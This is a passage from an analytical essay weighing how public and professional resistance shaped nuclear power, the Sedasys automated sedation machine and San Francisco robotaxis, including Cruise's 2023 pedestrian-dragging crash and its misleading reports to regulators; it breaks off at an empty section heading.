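Although nuclear power is not a form of automation, it belongs in this comparison because no other modern technology has met such large organised opposition. Bauer also judged in 1995 that researchers knew more about the effects of the anti-nuclear movement than about those of any other resistance. A reactor replaces a coal furnace rather than a worker, and its opponents mainly fear radiation. Delay also has different consequences than it does in the airline cockpit. Two-pilot flying is already very safe, so a delay in replacing it causes few deaths, whereas countries that did not build reactors often burned coal instead.

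A reactor splits uranium atoms to make heat, which boils water to drive a turbine. The fuel keeps giving off heat after the reactor shuts down, so it always needs cooling. If the cooling fails, the fuel can melt and radioactive material may escape.

Local protests at planned nuclear sites grew into national movements in the 1970s. Bauer thought the kind of choice people faced affected their resistance. A person can use a computer for some tasks and not for others, which scatters any resistance, but a country's decision on nuclear power is mostly a yes or a no.

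### Higher standards and higher costs

To make their plants acceptable, companies complied with the stricter safety standards that Bauer credited to the movement. The cost of building, running and cleaning up after the plants rose until it was doubtful whether they could compete. Bauer cited a 1983 book by the historian Joachim Radkau, in which the unit cost of nuclear electricity in 1980 was 571 percent of its 1968 level. Some of that increase may be inflation, since prices in general rose quickly in the 1970s. Bauer attributed the change in the industry's finances at least partly to public scrutiny by the movement.

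Comparing American states gives better evidence that opposition raised costs. Many environmentalists of the 1970s opposed nuclear plants but accepted coal as a "bridge fuel". *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) reports that nuclear plants cost more to build in states with more pro-environmental politics, while coal plants did not. A general rise in wages or interest rates would have raised the cost of both. The result is still a correlation, and those states may have had stricter regulators for other reasons.

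Opposition can raise costs by changing the rules during construction. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024), a preliminary study, describes how citizens can keep protesting after a plant is approved and how regulators can add requirements before it opens. Companies have stopped work on 90 unfinished reactors worldwide since the 1980s, 40 of them in the United States. None of this shows that the plants became safer, since an expensive rule may prevent a meltdown or only add paperwork.

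### Emergency cooling and Three Mile Island

Critics of nuclear power won at least one clear change to a safety rule. At long public hearings in 1972 and 1973, the Union of Concerned Scientists and local opponents challenged the rules on emergency cooling. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated reactors, tightened the rules at the end of 1973. Among other changes, it lowered the temperature limit for the metal tubes around the fuel during an accident from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit.

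The new rule did not prevent the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators misread their instruments, thought the reactor had too much water and cut the flow. About half of the core melted. The containment, a thick sealed building around the reactor, kept in almost all the radioactive material. Engineers had been putting reactors inside such buildings since the 1950s, before the mass movement began.

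A presidential commission blamed the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island on poor training, confusing control rooms and a complacent regulator. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had replaced the Atomic Energy Commission in 1975, then required better instruments, more training on simulators and an engineer to advise each shift. It also required emergency procedures that operators could follow without first working out what had gone wrong. Before the end of 1979 the power companies had set up their own body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, to inspect plants and share lessons. They had a financial motive, because an accident at one company's plant threatened all the others.

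American reactors then became safer by the usual measures. The number of events the NRC classed as significant fell from about 2.4 per reactor in 1985 to 0.1 in 1997. The reforms are a likely cause, but operators were also gaining experience and had a financial reason to avoid unplanned shutdowns. Makarin and colleagues cite research that found no detectable decline in safety after the United States deregulated its electricity markets in the late 1990s, which suggests the improvement did not depend on any one set of rules.

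It is unclear how much the protesters contributed to the reforms. Their warnings probably made it harder for officials to dismiss the accident as a fluke. But the reforms came from investigators who studied the operators' actions, and control-room layout had not been a major subject of protest.

### Reform after Chernobyl

The explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986 resulted from operators' mistakes and serious flaws in the reactor's design. The reactor's power could surge when cooling water turned to steam, and the control rods, which were supposed to stop the reaction, briefly sped it up as they entered the core. The reactor had no full containment building, and radioactive material escaped for about nine days.

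After the Chernobyl disaster, engineers studied and modified every reactor of the same type, according to Makarin and colleagues. Among other changes, they redesigned the control rods and cut the time needed to insert them from about 18 seconds to 12. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear body, strengthened its safety protocols, and governments promised to tell each other about accidents. GZERO Media (2026) also credits the disaster with new standards and faster shutdown systems.

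Protest could not have contributed much to the Soviet changes, because the government had allowed almost no public criticism of its reactors. In other countries the accident prompted both reform and protest, so it is difficult to tell how much of the reform was due to protest. Mehic (2020), in *The Electoral Consequences of Nuclear Fallout*, compared Swedish municipalities that had received different amounts of radioactive caesium. After allowing for earlier opinions on nuclear power, he found that voters in places with more fallout were more likely to choose the anti-nuclear Green Party, which entered parliament in 1988. The accident may therefore explain why a country had both stronger protests and stricter rules after 1986.

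The Soviet case gives some support to Bauer's comparison of resistance with pain. Soviet engineers had noticed the dangerous fault in the control rods at another plant in 1983, but nobody outside the programme could press them to fix it, and the reactor that exploded still had it. After the explosion, officials waited 36 hours before telling local residents. The Soviet Union differed from Western countries in many other ways, so this single comparison proves little.

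### How many reactors were never built?

Makarin and colleagues used records from the 34 countries that had ever built a nuclear plant. Before Chernobyl, the average democracy among them was adding about one reactor a year. Afterwards the number fell at once to less than one every two years, and later to almost none. Across all 34 countries, growth after 1986 was lower by 0.301 reactors per country per year, so over 38 years the shortfall was

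$$0.301 \times 34 \times 38 \approx 389$$

The calculation assumes that growth would otherwise have continued at its old pace for almost four decades. This is doubtful, because the slowdown began before 1986. Bauer notes that forecasters had already cut their projections heavily in the 1970s. American companies ordered no new reactors between 1978 and the accident, and the plants they opened in the early 1980s had been ordered years before. Growth in demand for electricity had also slowed. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* calls the accident just one factor in the industry's problems.

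Some of the opposition came from competitors. Compared with other firms, fossil-fuel companies gave about 40 percent more to American election campaigns in the election cycle of the Chernobyl accident, and about 49 percent more over the following decade. The evidence for this is fairly weak, and the rise in 1986 came from more companies giving rather than from larger gifts. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by mining unions made more anti-nuclear speeches after Chernobyl, but no more speeches about hospitals, health or clean water. Mokyr's meatpackers had a similar motive when they asked for inspection laws.

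### Estimating the deaths

To estimate how many years of life the missing reactors would have saved, Makarin and colleagues used satellite images from 2001 to 2020 to compare the haze over the city nearest each nuclear plant before and after the plant started up. Excluding China, the haze fell by about a fifth. They converted the change into fine-particle pollution, and then into life expectancy using published estimates of how such particles shorten lives. They estimated that one plant would save about 816,000 years of life, and 389 plants about 318 million.

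The direction of the result is believable but its size is not, and Makarin and colleagues say that the total should not be taken literally. The figure of 389 counts reactors, but the saving of 816,000 years is per plant, and many plants have two or more reactors. Their estimate for the United States alone is 141 million years. If each early death means ten lost years of life, that is about 370,000 deaths a year, more than most estimates of all American deaths from fine-particle pollution.

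Germany is a better test because its government closed working reactors suddenly and for political reasons. After an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan in March 2011, an estimated 250,000 Germans joined protests in the following weeks. Germany took eight older reactors offline and soon decided to close all 17 by 2022. It shut the last three in April 2023.

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, studied the ten reactor closures up to 2017. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly records of demand, weather, prices and power plant output, then used it to predict each plant's hourly output with and without the closures. Coal plants and imports made up most of the missing electricity. Toulouse School of Economics' *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* summarises the effects as 15 percent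 more output from fuel-burning plants, 37 percent more imports and 4 percent higher wholesale prices.

Jarvis and colleagues used the extra output at each plant to estimate the extra pollution nearby and the deaths it would cause. They estimated about 1,100 additional deaths a year, according to the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*. The total cost was about $12 billion a year. Those deaths made up over 70 percent of it, which implies a value of roughly $8 million per life. Avoided accidents and waste were worth at most $2 billion a year.

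In the version published in 2022, Jarvis and colleagues put the cost lower, at €3 billion to €8 billion a year. The estimate of 1,100 deaths comes from the earlier version, so it may be too high. In the published version, they still conclude that policymakers would have to considerably overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the closures worthwhile.

The main objection is that the closures may have encouraged some of the growth in renewables, in which case a comparison that takes renewables as given overstates the cost of the closures. Germany's renewable electricity capacity more than doubled between 2010 and 2017, from 52 to 112.5 gigawatts. In Grist's *The cost of Germany going off nuclear power*, a researcher named Delucchi said that everyone already knew coal probably did more harm than nuclear power, and that the important question was how much nuclear energy the world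 should have once it gave up fossil fuels. Jarvis agreed that academics already knew about coal's harm to health, but replied that the debate over the phase-out had concentrated on electricity prices and carbon emissions, with air pollution coming second. Delucchi's question matters for planning, but it doesn't account for the coal pollution people breathed in the meantime.

The number of deaths also depends on the rules for coal. *Health Impacts of Germany's Proposed Coal Power Plant Emissions Limits*, by the air pollution research group CREA, projected 26,000 deaths from German coal plants between 2022 and 2038. Requiring the best pollution controls on plants that run beyond 2030 would cut the figure to 9,200. Some of the harm from closing reactors therefore comes from weak pollution rules for coal plants. WePlanet (2026), which campaigns for nuclear power, puts the deaths from the phase-out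 at 24,000. It assumes that coal replaced almost all the lost output until 2023, although Jarvis and colleagues found that imports replaced a good deal of it.

### Cold homes in Japan

Japan stopped all of its reactors after Fukushima and burned more imported fuel instead, which made electricity more expensive. In a 2019 working paper, Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi asked whether people had died because they could not afford to keep warm. Prices rose more in regions that had relied more on nuclear power. The researchers used these differences to estimate how much households cut their electricity use, and how many more people died in very cold weather as a result.

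"Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle" estimates that higher electricity prices after Japan shut down its reactors caused at least 1,280 additional deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities with about 28 percent of the country's population. By that estimate, higher prices killed more people than the accident did. It leaves out deaths caused by smoke from the extra fossil fuel Japan burned, so the full toll of the shutdown was probably higher. But the government could have prevented some of the deaths by helping poorer households with their bills. Japan also stopped its reactors just after a disaster had exposed weaknesses in their defences against earthquakes and tsunamis, so keeping them all running was hardly a safe alternative in 2011.

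### Keeping old reactors running

Where new reactors did not replace old ones, the old ones often ran for longer. Makarin and colleagues estimated that after Chernobyl the average reactor in a democracy became almost four years older relative to reactors elsewhere. Using a list of nuclear incidents from 1950 to 2014, they also estimated that incidents were more frequent at older reactors and at those with older designs. On this basis, the predicted risk in democracies rose by 0.053 relative to other countries, or about a quarter of the average of 0.196.

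That prediction leaves out improvements to existing reactors. American reactors had far fewer significant events in 1997 than in 1985, although most were twelve years older, so better operation and new equipment can outweigh age. Incident records are also less complete outside democracies. The argument is more convincing for the worst accidents, because new designs can cool themselves by gravity and natural circulation without an operator or a pump. Makarin and colleagues quote estimates of 3 to 60 cases of core damage per 100 million reactor-years for the newest generation and 1,000 for the one before.

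Even Ukraine, where the Chernobyl disaster happened, could find it difficult to give up old plants. In 2016 The Nation's *30 Years After the Chernobyl Meltdown* reported that 12 of its 15 reactors would reach the end of their 30-year design lives by 2020, and that the government was upgrading them to run for longer. Germany instead closed its older reactors first. Resistance to new reactors tends to prolong the use of old ones, while resistance to all reactors tends to prolong the use of coal. In the harm calculation, old reactors and coal are the methods that new reactors would displace.

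### What the death counts leave out

Opponents of nuclear power can fairly object that counts of deaths per year leave out much of the harm from a disaster. Chernobyl contaminated about 3,100 square kilometres, an area larger than Luxembourg, so badly that people had to leave. More than 500,000 people worked on the emergency response and the clean-up, which cost an estimated $68 billion. In 1991 the disaster took up 22 percent of Belarus's national budget. Restrictions on sheep farms in parts of Britain lasted until 2012.

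They can also object that forecasts of rare disasters have been too optimistic. Makarin and colleagues quote one core-damage accident per 20,000 years for a current American reactor. The world's reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years in total, and five cores have melted at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. This record probably overstates the danger of a German plant, because it includes a bad Soviet design and three reactors that the same tsunami disabled, but it is a good reason to distrust the forecasts.

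Even at the historical rate of nuclear disasters, the German closures do not look worthwhile on cost alone. If each reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl or Fukushima, which is roughly that rate, the ten reactors that Germany closed by 2017 would have had one every thousand years on average. The closures cost €3 billion to €8 billion a year, so they would break even only if the disaster did €3 trillion to €8 trillion of damage. The Nation puts the economic damage from Chernobyl at hundreds of billions of dollars. An accident near a large German city might cost far more, but the damage would have to be many times greater than Chernobyl's for the closures to break even.

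Nuclear waste is a stronger argument against building a country's first reactor than against running an existing one. Used fuel stays dangerous for many thousands of years, and few countries have settled where to put it. But closing a reactor early avoids only the waste it would still have produced, and the country must find a place for the rest anyway. Jarvis and colleagues also included waste in the $2 billion of annual benefits, though harm to people thousands of years from now is difficult to price.

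The connection with weapons is harder to quantify. Bauer points out that nuclear power inherited secrecy from its military origins. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The risk of such diversion is a serious concern in deciding which countries should acquire the technology, but it has little bearing on whether Germany should have burned more coal in 2012.

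In a 2015 survey, more than 81 percent of Germans still favoured the phase-out. Jarvis and colleagues suggest that people overestimate the danger of nuclear accidents and notice air pollution less. Some supporters may have understood the odds but cared more about avoiding a disaster that empties a region than about preventing the same number of deaths spread across a country.

### Applying the three tests

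Adoption of nuclear power came later, and in several countries it stopped. But high costs, cheaper alternatives and slower growth in demand had already reduced orders for new plants before Chernobyl, and nobody has convincingly separated the effect of the anti-nuclear movement from the effects of these factors. The political cause is much clearer in Germany's 2011 decision to phase out nuclear power, although the Fukushima accident and the protests acted together.

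Both plant designs and rules changed. Opponents could bring about a change before any major accident, as the American cooling rules of 1973 show. The larger reforms followed Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and investigators and engineers worked out most of their content.

American reactors became safer, but mostly for reasons other than protest. Public resistance also had little room to improve safety. Our World in Data, a research website, estimates that coal power causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, mostly from air pollution, while nuclear power causes about 0.03, including deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima.

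A generous assumption is that nuclear power would have killed ten times as many people per terawatt-hour without the movement, or 0.3. Stricter standards would then have saved 0.27 lives per terawatt-hour of nuclear electricity, while each terawatt-hour they shifted to coal would have caused about 25 deaths. The standards would do more harm than good if the electricity they shifted to coal exceeded about 1 percent of what reactors went on producing. Gas kills about 3 people per terawatt-hour, so the limit for a shift to gas is about 10 percent. A shift to wind or solar power would remove most of the harm from the delay.

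## Anaesthetists and the Sedasys sedation machine

Sedasys was a machine that sedated patients during bowel and stomach examinations without an anaesthetist in the room. Unlike a nuclear reactor, it could be tested in a randomised trial, and its makers ran one before selling it in the United States. American anaesthetists opposed it for years. Like the airline pilots, they said that removing a trained person was dangerous, and they also had work to protect. Johnson & Johnson, whose subsidiary Ethicon made Sedasys, withdrew it in March 2016, when only a handful of facilities were using it.

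### How it worked

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the patient's bowel. An upper endoscopy does the same for the throat and stomach. Traditionally, a nurse sedates the patient with midazolam and an opioid, directed by the doctor doing the examination. The alternative is propofol, which wears off much faster but can stop a patient's breathing if the dose is too high. Its American label therefore restricts its use to people trained in general anaesthesia.

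*New machine could one day replace anesthesiologists* (Frankel, 2015) reported that anaesthetists charged up to $2,000 per procedure, while Sedasys cost $150 to $200. Before her colonoscopy, a patient in Toledo, Ohio, asked a family friend who was an anaesthetist about the machine, and he told her, "That's going to replace me."

The medical team chose a dose rate. Sedasys calculated a starting dose from the patient's weight, gave it over three minutes and then continued at the chosen rate. Sensors measured the patient's blood oxygen, breathing, heart rate and blood pressure. The machine also regularly prompted the patient to squeeze a handset, and limited increases in the dose according to the response.

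If blood oxygen fell to 92 percent, Sedasys paused the drug and restarted it at a lower rate once the patient recovered. If oxygen fell much further or breathing stopped, it cut off the drug until someone restarted it. It also increased the patient's oxygen supply when blood oxygen dropped. Sedasys could reduce the dose on its own, but only a person could raise it, by entering a higher rate or pressing a button for an extra dose, so people still made the decisions most likely to sedate a patient too deeply. Staff used the button in 77 percent of the colonoscopies in the trial.

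### What the trial measured

The trial took place at eight American sites in 2007. Researchers randomly assigned 496 adults to Sedasys and 504 to their site's usual midazolam and opioid. In both groups, nurses without training in general anaesthesia gave the drugs, and everyone knew which treatment each patient was getting.

The main outcome combined how far blood oxygen fell below 90 percent with how long it stayed below that level. A patient who spent a minute at 85 percent would score about 300. These are the main results in the *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013) from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices.

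| Result | Sedasys | Midazolam and opioid |
|---|---|---|
| Average low-oxygen score, colonoscopy | 17.8 | 98.8 |
| Average low-oxygen score, upper endoscopy | 38.6 | 60.2 |
| Colonoscopy patients below 90 percent for over 15 seconds | 5% | 15% |
| Colonoscopy patients who stopped breathing for over 30 seconds | 35% | 33% |
| All patients sedated more deeply than intended | 2.4% | 1.0% |
| Average recovery time, colonoscopy | 2.7 minutes | 6.3 minutes |

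The difference in oxygen scores between Sedasys and the usual drugs was statistically significant for colonoscopy but not for upper endoscopy. Two sites accounted for about four fifths of the low-oxygen score among colonoscopy patients on the usual drugs, but Sedasys still did significantly better when those sites were excluded.

Sedasys may have done better mainly because it gave patients more oxygen. Patients in the two groups stopped breathing about equally often, but only Sedasys automatically raised the oxygen flow, from 2 litres a minute to 8 or 12. Patients benefit whatever the reason, but a nurse can also turn up the oxygen without the machine.

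Sedasys sedated 12 patients more deeply than intended, compared with 5 in the other group. The difference could be due to chance, but it worried the FDA more than any other result.

The trial was too small to measure rare disasters. None of the 496 Sedasys patients suffered serious harm, but when no harm occurs among $n$ patients, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ at the usual 95 percent confidence, which here is about one in 165. If the machine were used for all of the roughly 14 million colonoscopies Americans have each year and killed one patient in 10,000, about 1,400 people would die annually. A trial of this size would have about a 95 percent chance of recording no such death. KevinMD (2013), a medical blog, made the same general point when it called for larger studies of patients' outcomes.

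The trial also left out the comparison that mattered most to anaesthetists, because no patient received propofol from one of them. The FDA asked for such a control group after rejecting the machine. *Johnson & Johnson and FDA Clash Over Rejection of Sedative*, in Becker's ASC Review, reports the company's complaint that the agency had never raised the idea before. Both had a reasonable case, since the trial compared Sedasys with the drugs nurses were already giving, but the company also hoped to replace anaesthetists.

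### From refusal to approval

The company applied for approval in March 2008. In May 2009 an expert panel voted 8 to 2 in favour, with conditions. The American Society of Anesthesiologists had objected to the thin safety data, the machine's limited ability to measure oxygen and carbon dioxide, and its inability to prevent or manage loss of consciousness. Becker's Hospital Review's *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device* lists these objections and reports that the society supported the FDA's refusal in 2010.

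The agency had three reasons for refusing: patients had gone into deeper sedation than intended, nobody had tested how the company's training programme affected patients, and extra training in keeping airways open did not seem enough for staff without a background in anaesthesia. All three concerned the society's objection about loss of consciousness. Citeline's *Ethicon Gains PMA For SEDASYS; Opens New Opportunity In GI Medicine* notes that the refusal followed anaesthetists' complaints. But the agency also had the trial results and the restrictive propofol label to consider, so it might have refused without the complaints.

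Europe and Canada approved Sedasys in May 2010. In the United States the company won the right to an appeal, which the FDA had granted only once before, more than 20 years earlier, according to Becker's ASC Review's *FDA Reconsiders Approval of Personalized Sedation System*. The company withdrew the appeal before the hearing in December 2011, and the agency agreed to review the application again. It approved the machine on 3 May 2013, with these conditions:

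- Staff could use it only on adults who were healthy or had mild illness, only for colonoscopy and upper endoscopy, and only for minimal to moderate sedation.
- One trained member of the team had to manage the sedation and do nothing else during the procedure.
- An anaesthetist or other professional trained in general anaesthesia had to be on site and immediately available.
- The company had to run two further studies, which could lead the FDA to drop the requirement for an anaesthetist on site.

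The conditions answered most of the society's objections. The new studies addressed the limited data, and the training and on-site anaesthetist addressed the risk of patients losing consciousness. A staff member assigned only to watch the patient partly made up for the limits of the sensors. The trial gave the best grounds for excluding upper endoscopy, where the oxygen result was not significant. One panel member proposed that exclusion in 2009, but nobody seconded it.

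The society then set up a committee on the restrictions and planned to discuss supervision, training and the new studies with the company, according to *ASA Launches Response to FDA's Approval of SEDASYS Sedation System* in Becker's ASC Review. Frankel writes that the society gave up outright opposition once approval looked likely and pressed for restrictive guidelines instead.

### Why it failed

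Sedasys went on sale in October 2014, and by May 2015 four American hospitals were using it. That month Ethicon began a recall because disinfectants not listed in the instructions had damaged the plastic of some control units. The FDA put the recall in its most serious class, according to ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS*.

When Ethicon gave up the machine, it said only that it wanted to invest in areas with better prospects. Gapinski reported in *Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System* that the machine had been slow to find customers, and that a month earlier Johnson & Johnson had announced about 3,000 job cuts in its medical device business.

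Professional resistance is one explanation for the poor sales. *Case study*, a short analysis by the US government's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, lists the society's opposition first among the causes. An administrator at the Toledo hospital had to overcome staff objections to bring in the machine. State rules could also restrict what nurses were allowed to do. But resistance cannot explain why hospitals that had no objection to the machine did not buy it.

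The device had real weaknesses. Mahmoud and Mason (2018), in *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics*, blame its failure on three of them: it could not deepen sedation on its own, its dosing schedule was too slow for short examinations, and it was limited to moderate sedation, which left patients and doctors dissatisfied. Both are anaesthetists, so they may prefer explanations that blame the machine. The dissatisfaction they describe also fits poorly with the trial, where doctors rated Sedasys well above the usual drugs. However, those doctors were not comparing it with propofol given by an anaesthetist, which many patients could already choose. Goudra, Singh and Chandrasekhara (2014), in *SEDASYS®, airway, oxygenation, and ventilation*, warned before the launch that these examinations often need deep sedation and that the machine might raise costs.

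The government analysis contains the doubtful claim that the company made the machine unable to raise the dose in order to win approval. The early studies came before the application, and the FDA's account of them already describes staff requesting higher doses and the machine checking whether to allow them. Those studies also aimed for moderate sedation. The company probably chose a cautious design because it expected a cautious regulator. It also had anaesthetists' advice from the start, and according to KevinMD, a Stanford anaesthetist chaired the panel that guided the machine's development.

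The way anaesthesia is paid for also discouraged hospitals from using the machine. American anaesthetists normally bill the insurer or the patient separately, whereas a hospital or clinic buys its own equipment. A hospital that replaced an anaesthetist with Sedasys could therefore save an insurer more than $1,000 while adding to its own costs. The hospital gained mainly if patients recovered faster. In Toledo, patients could leave after about 15 minutes, and managers hoped to add two or three colonoscopies to the 15 that each suite did in a day.

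The requirement for an anaesthetist on site probably made this problem worse. It ruled out clinics with no anaesthetist, which stood to gain the most from a machine that gave propofol without one. Seven of the eight trial sites were outpatient surgery or endoscopy centres rather than hospitals. Where an anaesthetist was already in the building, patients could often get propofol without the machine.

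Yet Ethicon gave up the whole business, including in Europe and Canada, where it had won approval earlier and the American conditions did not apply. This suggests that the conditions were not the only problem, although local rules and payment systems may have caused difficulties there too. The most likely explanation is that the machine was limited and saved money mostly for people who did not have to buy it, and that the anaesthetists' resistance and the conditions narrowed its market further.

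### Safer, or only harder to sell?

The anaesthetists' resistance probably contributed to a delay. American approval came three years after European approval and four years after the expert panel's vote. Another 17 months passed before the launch, partly because the FDA had to approve design changes and a new factory, which was unrelated to the resistance.

The rules changed more clearly than the design did. The required training went beyond what staff in these clinics usually received, and the FDA thought it might make sedation safer even without the machine. Some of it covered how to respond when a patient stops breathing, the most likely way for propofol to kill. These conditions plausibly lowered the hazard rate.

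The company stopped both follow-up studies of Sedasys, so their questions went unanswered. One was meant to check how staff responded to alarms in 866 patients, and a single confirmed failure to respond could have kept the anaesthetist requirement in place. It ended after 51 patients, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Sedasys Post Approval Study Users Response to System Alarms*.

The other study would have followed 7,430 patients and counted how often an anaesthetist had to step in to rescue a patient. The machine would have passed if there were no rescues, or only one that had nothing to do with faulty training. If the true rate were one in 1,000, about seven patients would need rescuing and the chance of seeing one or none would be only about 0.5 percent, so the test was good at catching a dangerous machine. But a fairly safe machine, with a true rate of one in 5,000, would still have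 failed about 44 percent of the time.

At Toledo's pace, four suites could have treated 7,430 patients in about six months if every patient had qualified. But the company had too little commercial reason to continue, partly because of the anaesthetist requirement.

Withdrawing Sedasys probably left some patients worse off. The trial suggests that about ten more in every 100 colonoscopy patients had a spell of low oxygen with the usual drugs than with Sedasys. Patients given the usual drugs also took longer to wake up. Most brief spells of low oxygen are harmless, so it is unclear whether any of these patients came to lasting harm. Patients whose alternative to Sedasys was an anaesthetist lost no known safety benefit, but they or their insurers kept paying the anaesthetist's fee.

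### Automated sedation since 2016

No similar machine has come into wide use in America since Sedasys. The FDA's *Post-Approval Studies (PAS) Database* now lists the approval under another company, Scott Laboratories, and both post-approval studies as terminated. By 2015, a more ambitious Canadian machine, iControl-RP, which monitored brain waves, had sedated children in tests but had not found a corporate backer, according to The Washington Post's *We are convinced the machine can do better than human anesthesiologists* (2015).

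*Robotic Anesthesia*, a 2014 article, overstated its case when it argued that only regulation was holding back fully automated anaesthesia. Its evidence was more than two decades of experiments showing that machines could give propofol safely, but small experiments cannot rule out rare deaths any better than the Sedasys trial could.

Machines that help anaesthetists have done better. Anaesthetists in many countries, though not the United States, routinely use pumps that calculate the dose needed to reach a chosen drug concentration in the body. Mahmoud and Mason put the number of patients at millions a year. Anaesthetists' fear for their jobs is a poor explanation for the American exception, since these pumps leave them in charge.

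Researchers have also tried using artificial intelligence to assist sedation staff. In a randomised trial reported in *Evaluating the effect of an artificial intelligence system on the anesthesia quality* (2022), patients woke sooner and had fewer adverse events when staff had help from a system called ENDOANGEL.

Some hospitals let doctors who are not anaesthetists give propofol without a machine like Sedasys. *Feasibility and Safety Profile of Non‐anesthesiologist‐administered Propofol During Colorectal Endoscopic Submucosal Dissection* (2026) describes 454 procedures to remove growths from the bowel at one hospital. Doctors had to attend a lecture by an anaesthetist and pass a test before giving the drug. While one doctor operated, a second doctor and a nurse gave the propofol and watched the patient. The hospital's chief anaesthetist oversaw the programme.

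## Robotaxis, from San Francisco in 2023 to 2026

Ethicon withdrew Sedasys before follow-up studies could show how safe it was. Robotaxis stayed on the road despite fierce opposition, so there is much more evidence about their safety. In 2023, Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, was competing in San Francisco with Cruise, which belonged mostly to General Motors (GM). Cruise lost its permits after a crash and later closed, while Waymo now carries passengers in several American cities.

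Fire and police departments reported dangerous incidents, protesters put traffic cones on robotaxis, crowds burned some of them, and unions backed bills that would require a human on board. Of these, the departments' reports did the most to change the rules.

### The vote of August 2023

In California, the state decides whether robotaxis may operate, not the cities. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) judges whether the cars can drive safely, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) licenses them to carry passengers. In December 2022, Cruise asked the CPUC for permission to charge for driverless rides anywhere in San Francisco at any hour. It could already offer free driverless rides throughout the city at all hours, and could charge for rides in parts of the city between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m.

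The city's transport agencies and its disability office objected. Between late May and the end of 2022, people had called 911 about 92 unplanned stops by driverless cars, most of them Cruise's. Some cars had blocked buses and trams, obstructed a fire engine on its way to an emergency, or run over a fire hose. The city wanted the commission to restrict the paid service rather than ban it, by keeping it out of downtown and off the streets at peak hours and letting the fleet grow only in set steps. It also wanted the commission to make the companies publish data on their stops.

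The commission's staff decided that this was not a proper protest, because it reopened a settled decision and raised policy objections. In the CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023), the commission called the incidents concerning and accepted that near misses could be early signs of worse incidents, but it set no limits on hours, area or fleet size. The DMV had already approved the cars for the whole city, and the commission had no minimum standard for how well they had to drive. Cruise also had many supporters, including two national organisations of blind people and a local electricians' union.

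The city had calculated that Cruise's cars had injury crashes much more often than the average driver. The commission replied, correctly, that six months and about 790,000 miles were too little data. Human drivers would have had only about two injury crashes over that distance, at the rate of 2.80 per million miles that Waymo's researchers later used for them. But with so little data, Cruise could not show that its cars were safer than people either. The commission put the burden of proof on the objectors, whereas the European aviation regulator put it on the manufacturers that wanted to fly with one pilot awake.

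On 10 August 2023 the commission approved both companies' requests by three votes to one. Mission Local (2023), a San Francisco news site, reported that John Reynolds, who voted in favour, had been Cruise's lawyer until 2021 and did not recuse himself. Senior police and fire officials had told the commission that the cars were "not ready for prime time". The dissenting commissioner wanted to wait until 1 November so that the companies could explain how they would keep out of emergency scenes.

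Within about a week, a Cruise car collided with a fire truck that had its emergency lights on. Cruise then halved its fleet in the city. InsideEVs, a car news site, reported that the DMV had asked for the cut, while staff of a state legislative committee described it as voluntary.

### The crash and the missing 20 feet

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman in a crosswalk near Fifth and Market Streets and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked hard, ran over her and stopped. The car's software did not detect that she was underneath, so the car began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.

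Cruise met the DMV and the highway patrol the next day. According to the California DMV's suspension order (2023), the video officials saw ended at the first stop, and nobody from Cruise mentioned that the car had moved again. The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October.

Cruise also left the dragging out of a written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, which had specifically asked what happened after the crash. It sent NHTSA the full video the same day but did not correct the omission in its next report, ten days after the crash. Cruise later admitted to a criminal charge of filing a false record to influence the investigation and agreed to pay $500,000, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal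 Investigation*.

On 24 October 2023 the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver. The *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists the cars' performance and the company's misrepresentation of safety information among the grounds for the suspension. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reported that the lawyers found Cruise's staff had not set out to deceive regulators. They blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgement and an "us versus them" attitude. The finding about intent is hard to reconcile with the charge that Cruise later admitted. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, also noted that the firm's clients included GM and that its findings did not cover GM's internal discussions.

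Some early news coverage wrongly blamed the Cruise car for the original collision. According to Cruise's summary of the investigation, its leaders were so intent on correcting this that they told officials about the hit-and-run driver and left out the dragging. Public hostility seems to have drawn managers' attention to Cruise's reputation and away from the fault, which is nearly the opposite of what Bauer's comparison of resistance with pain would predict.

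GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024. The company's announcement, GM (2024), cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business. GM expected to save more than $1 billion a year. KQED's *After Losing Billions, GM Ends Effort to Develop Cruise Robotaxis* describes the crash and the lost permits as background to the decision. After fourteen months of suspension, Cruise still had costs but no driverless service in its main city, so the commercial reasons were partly a result of the crash.

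### Opposition or the crash?

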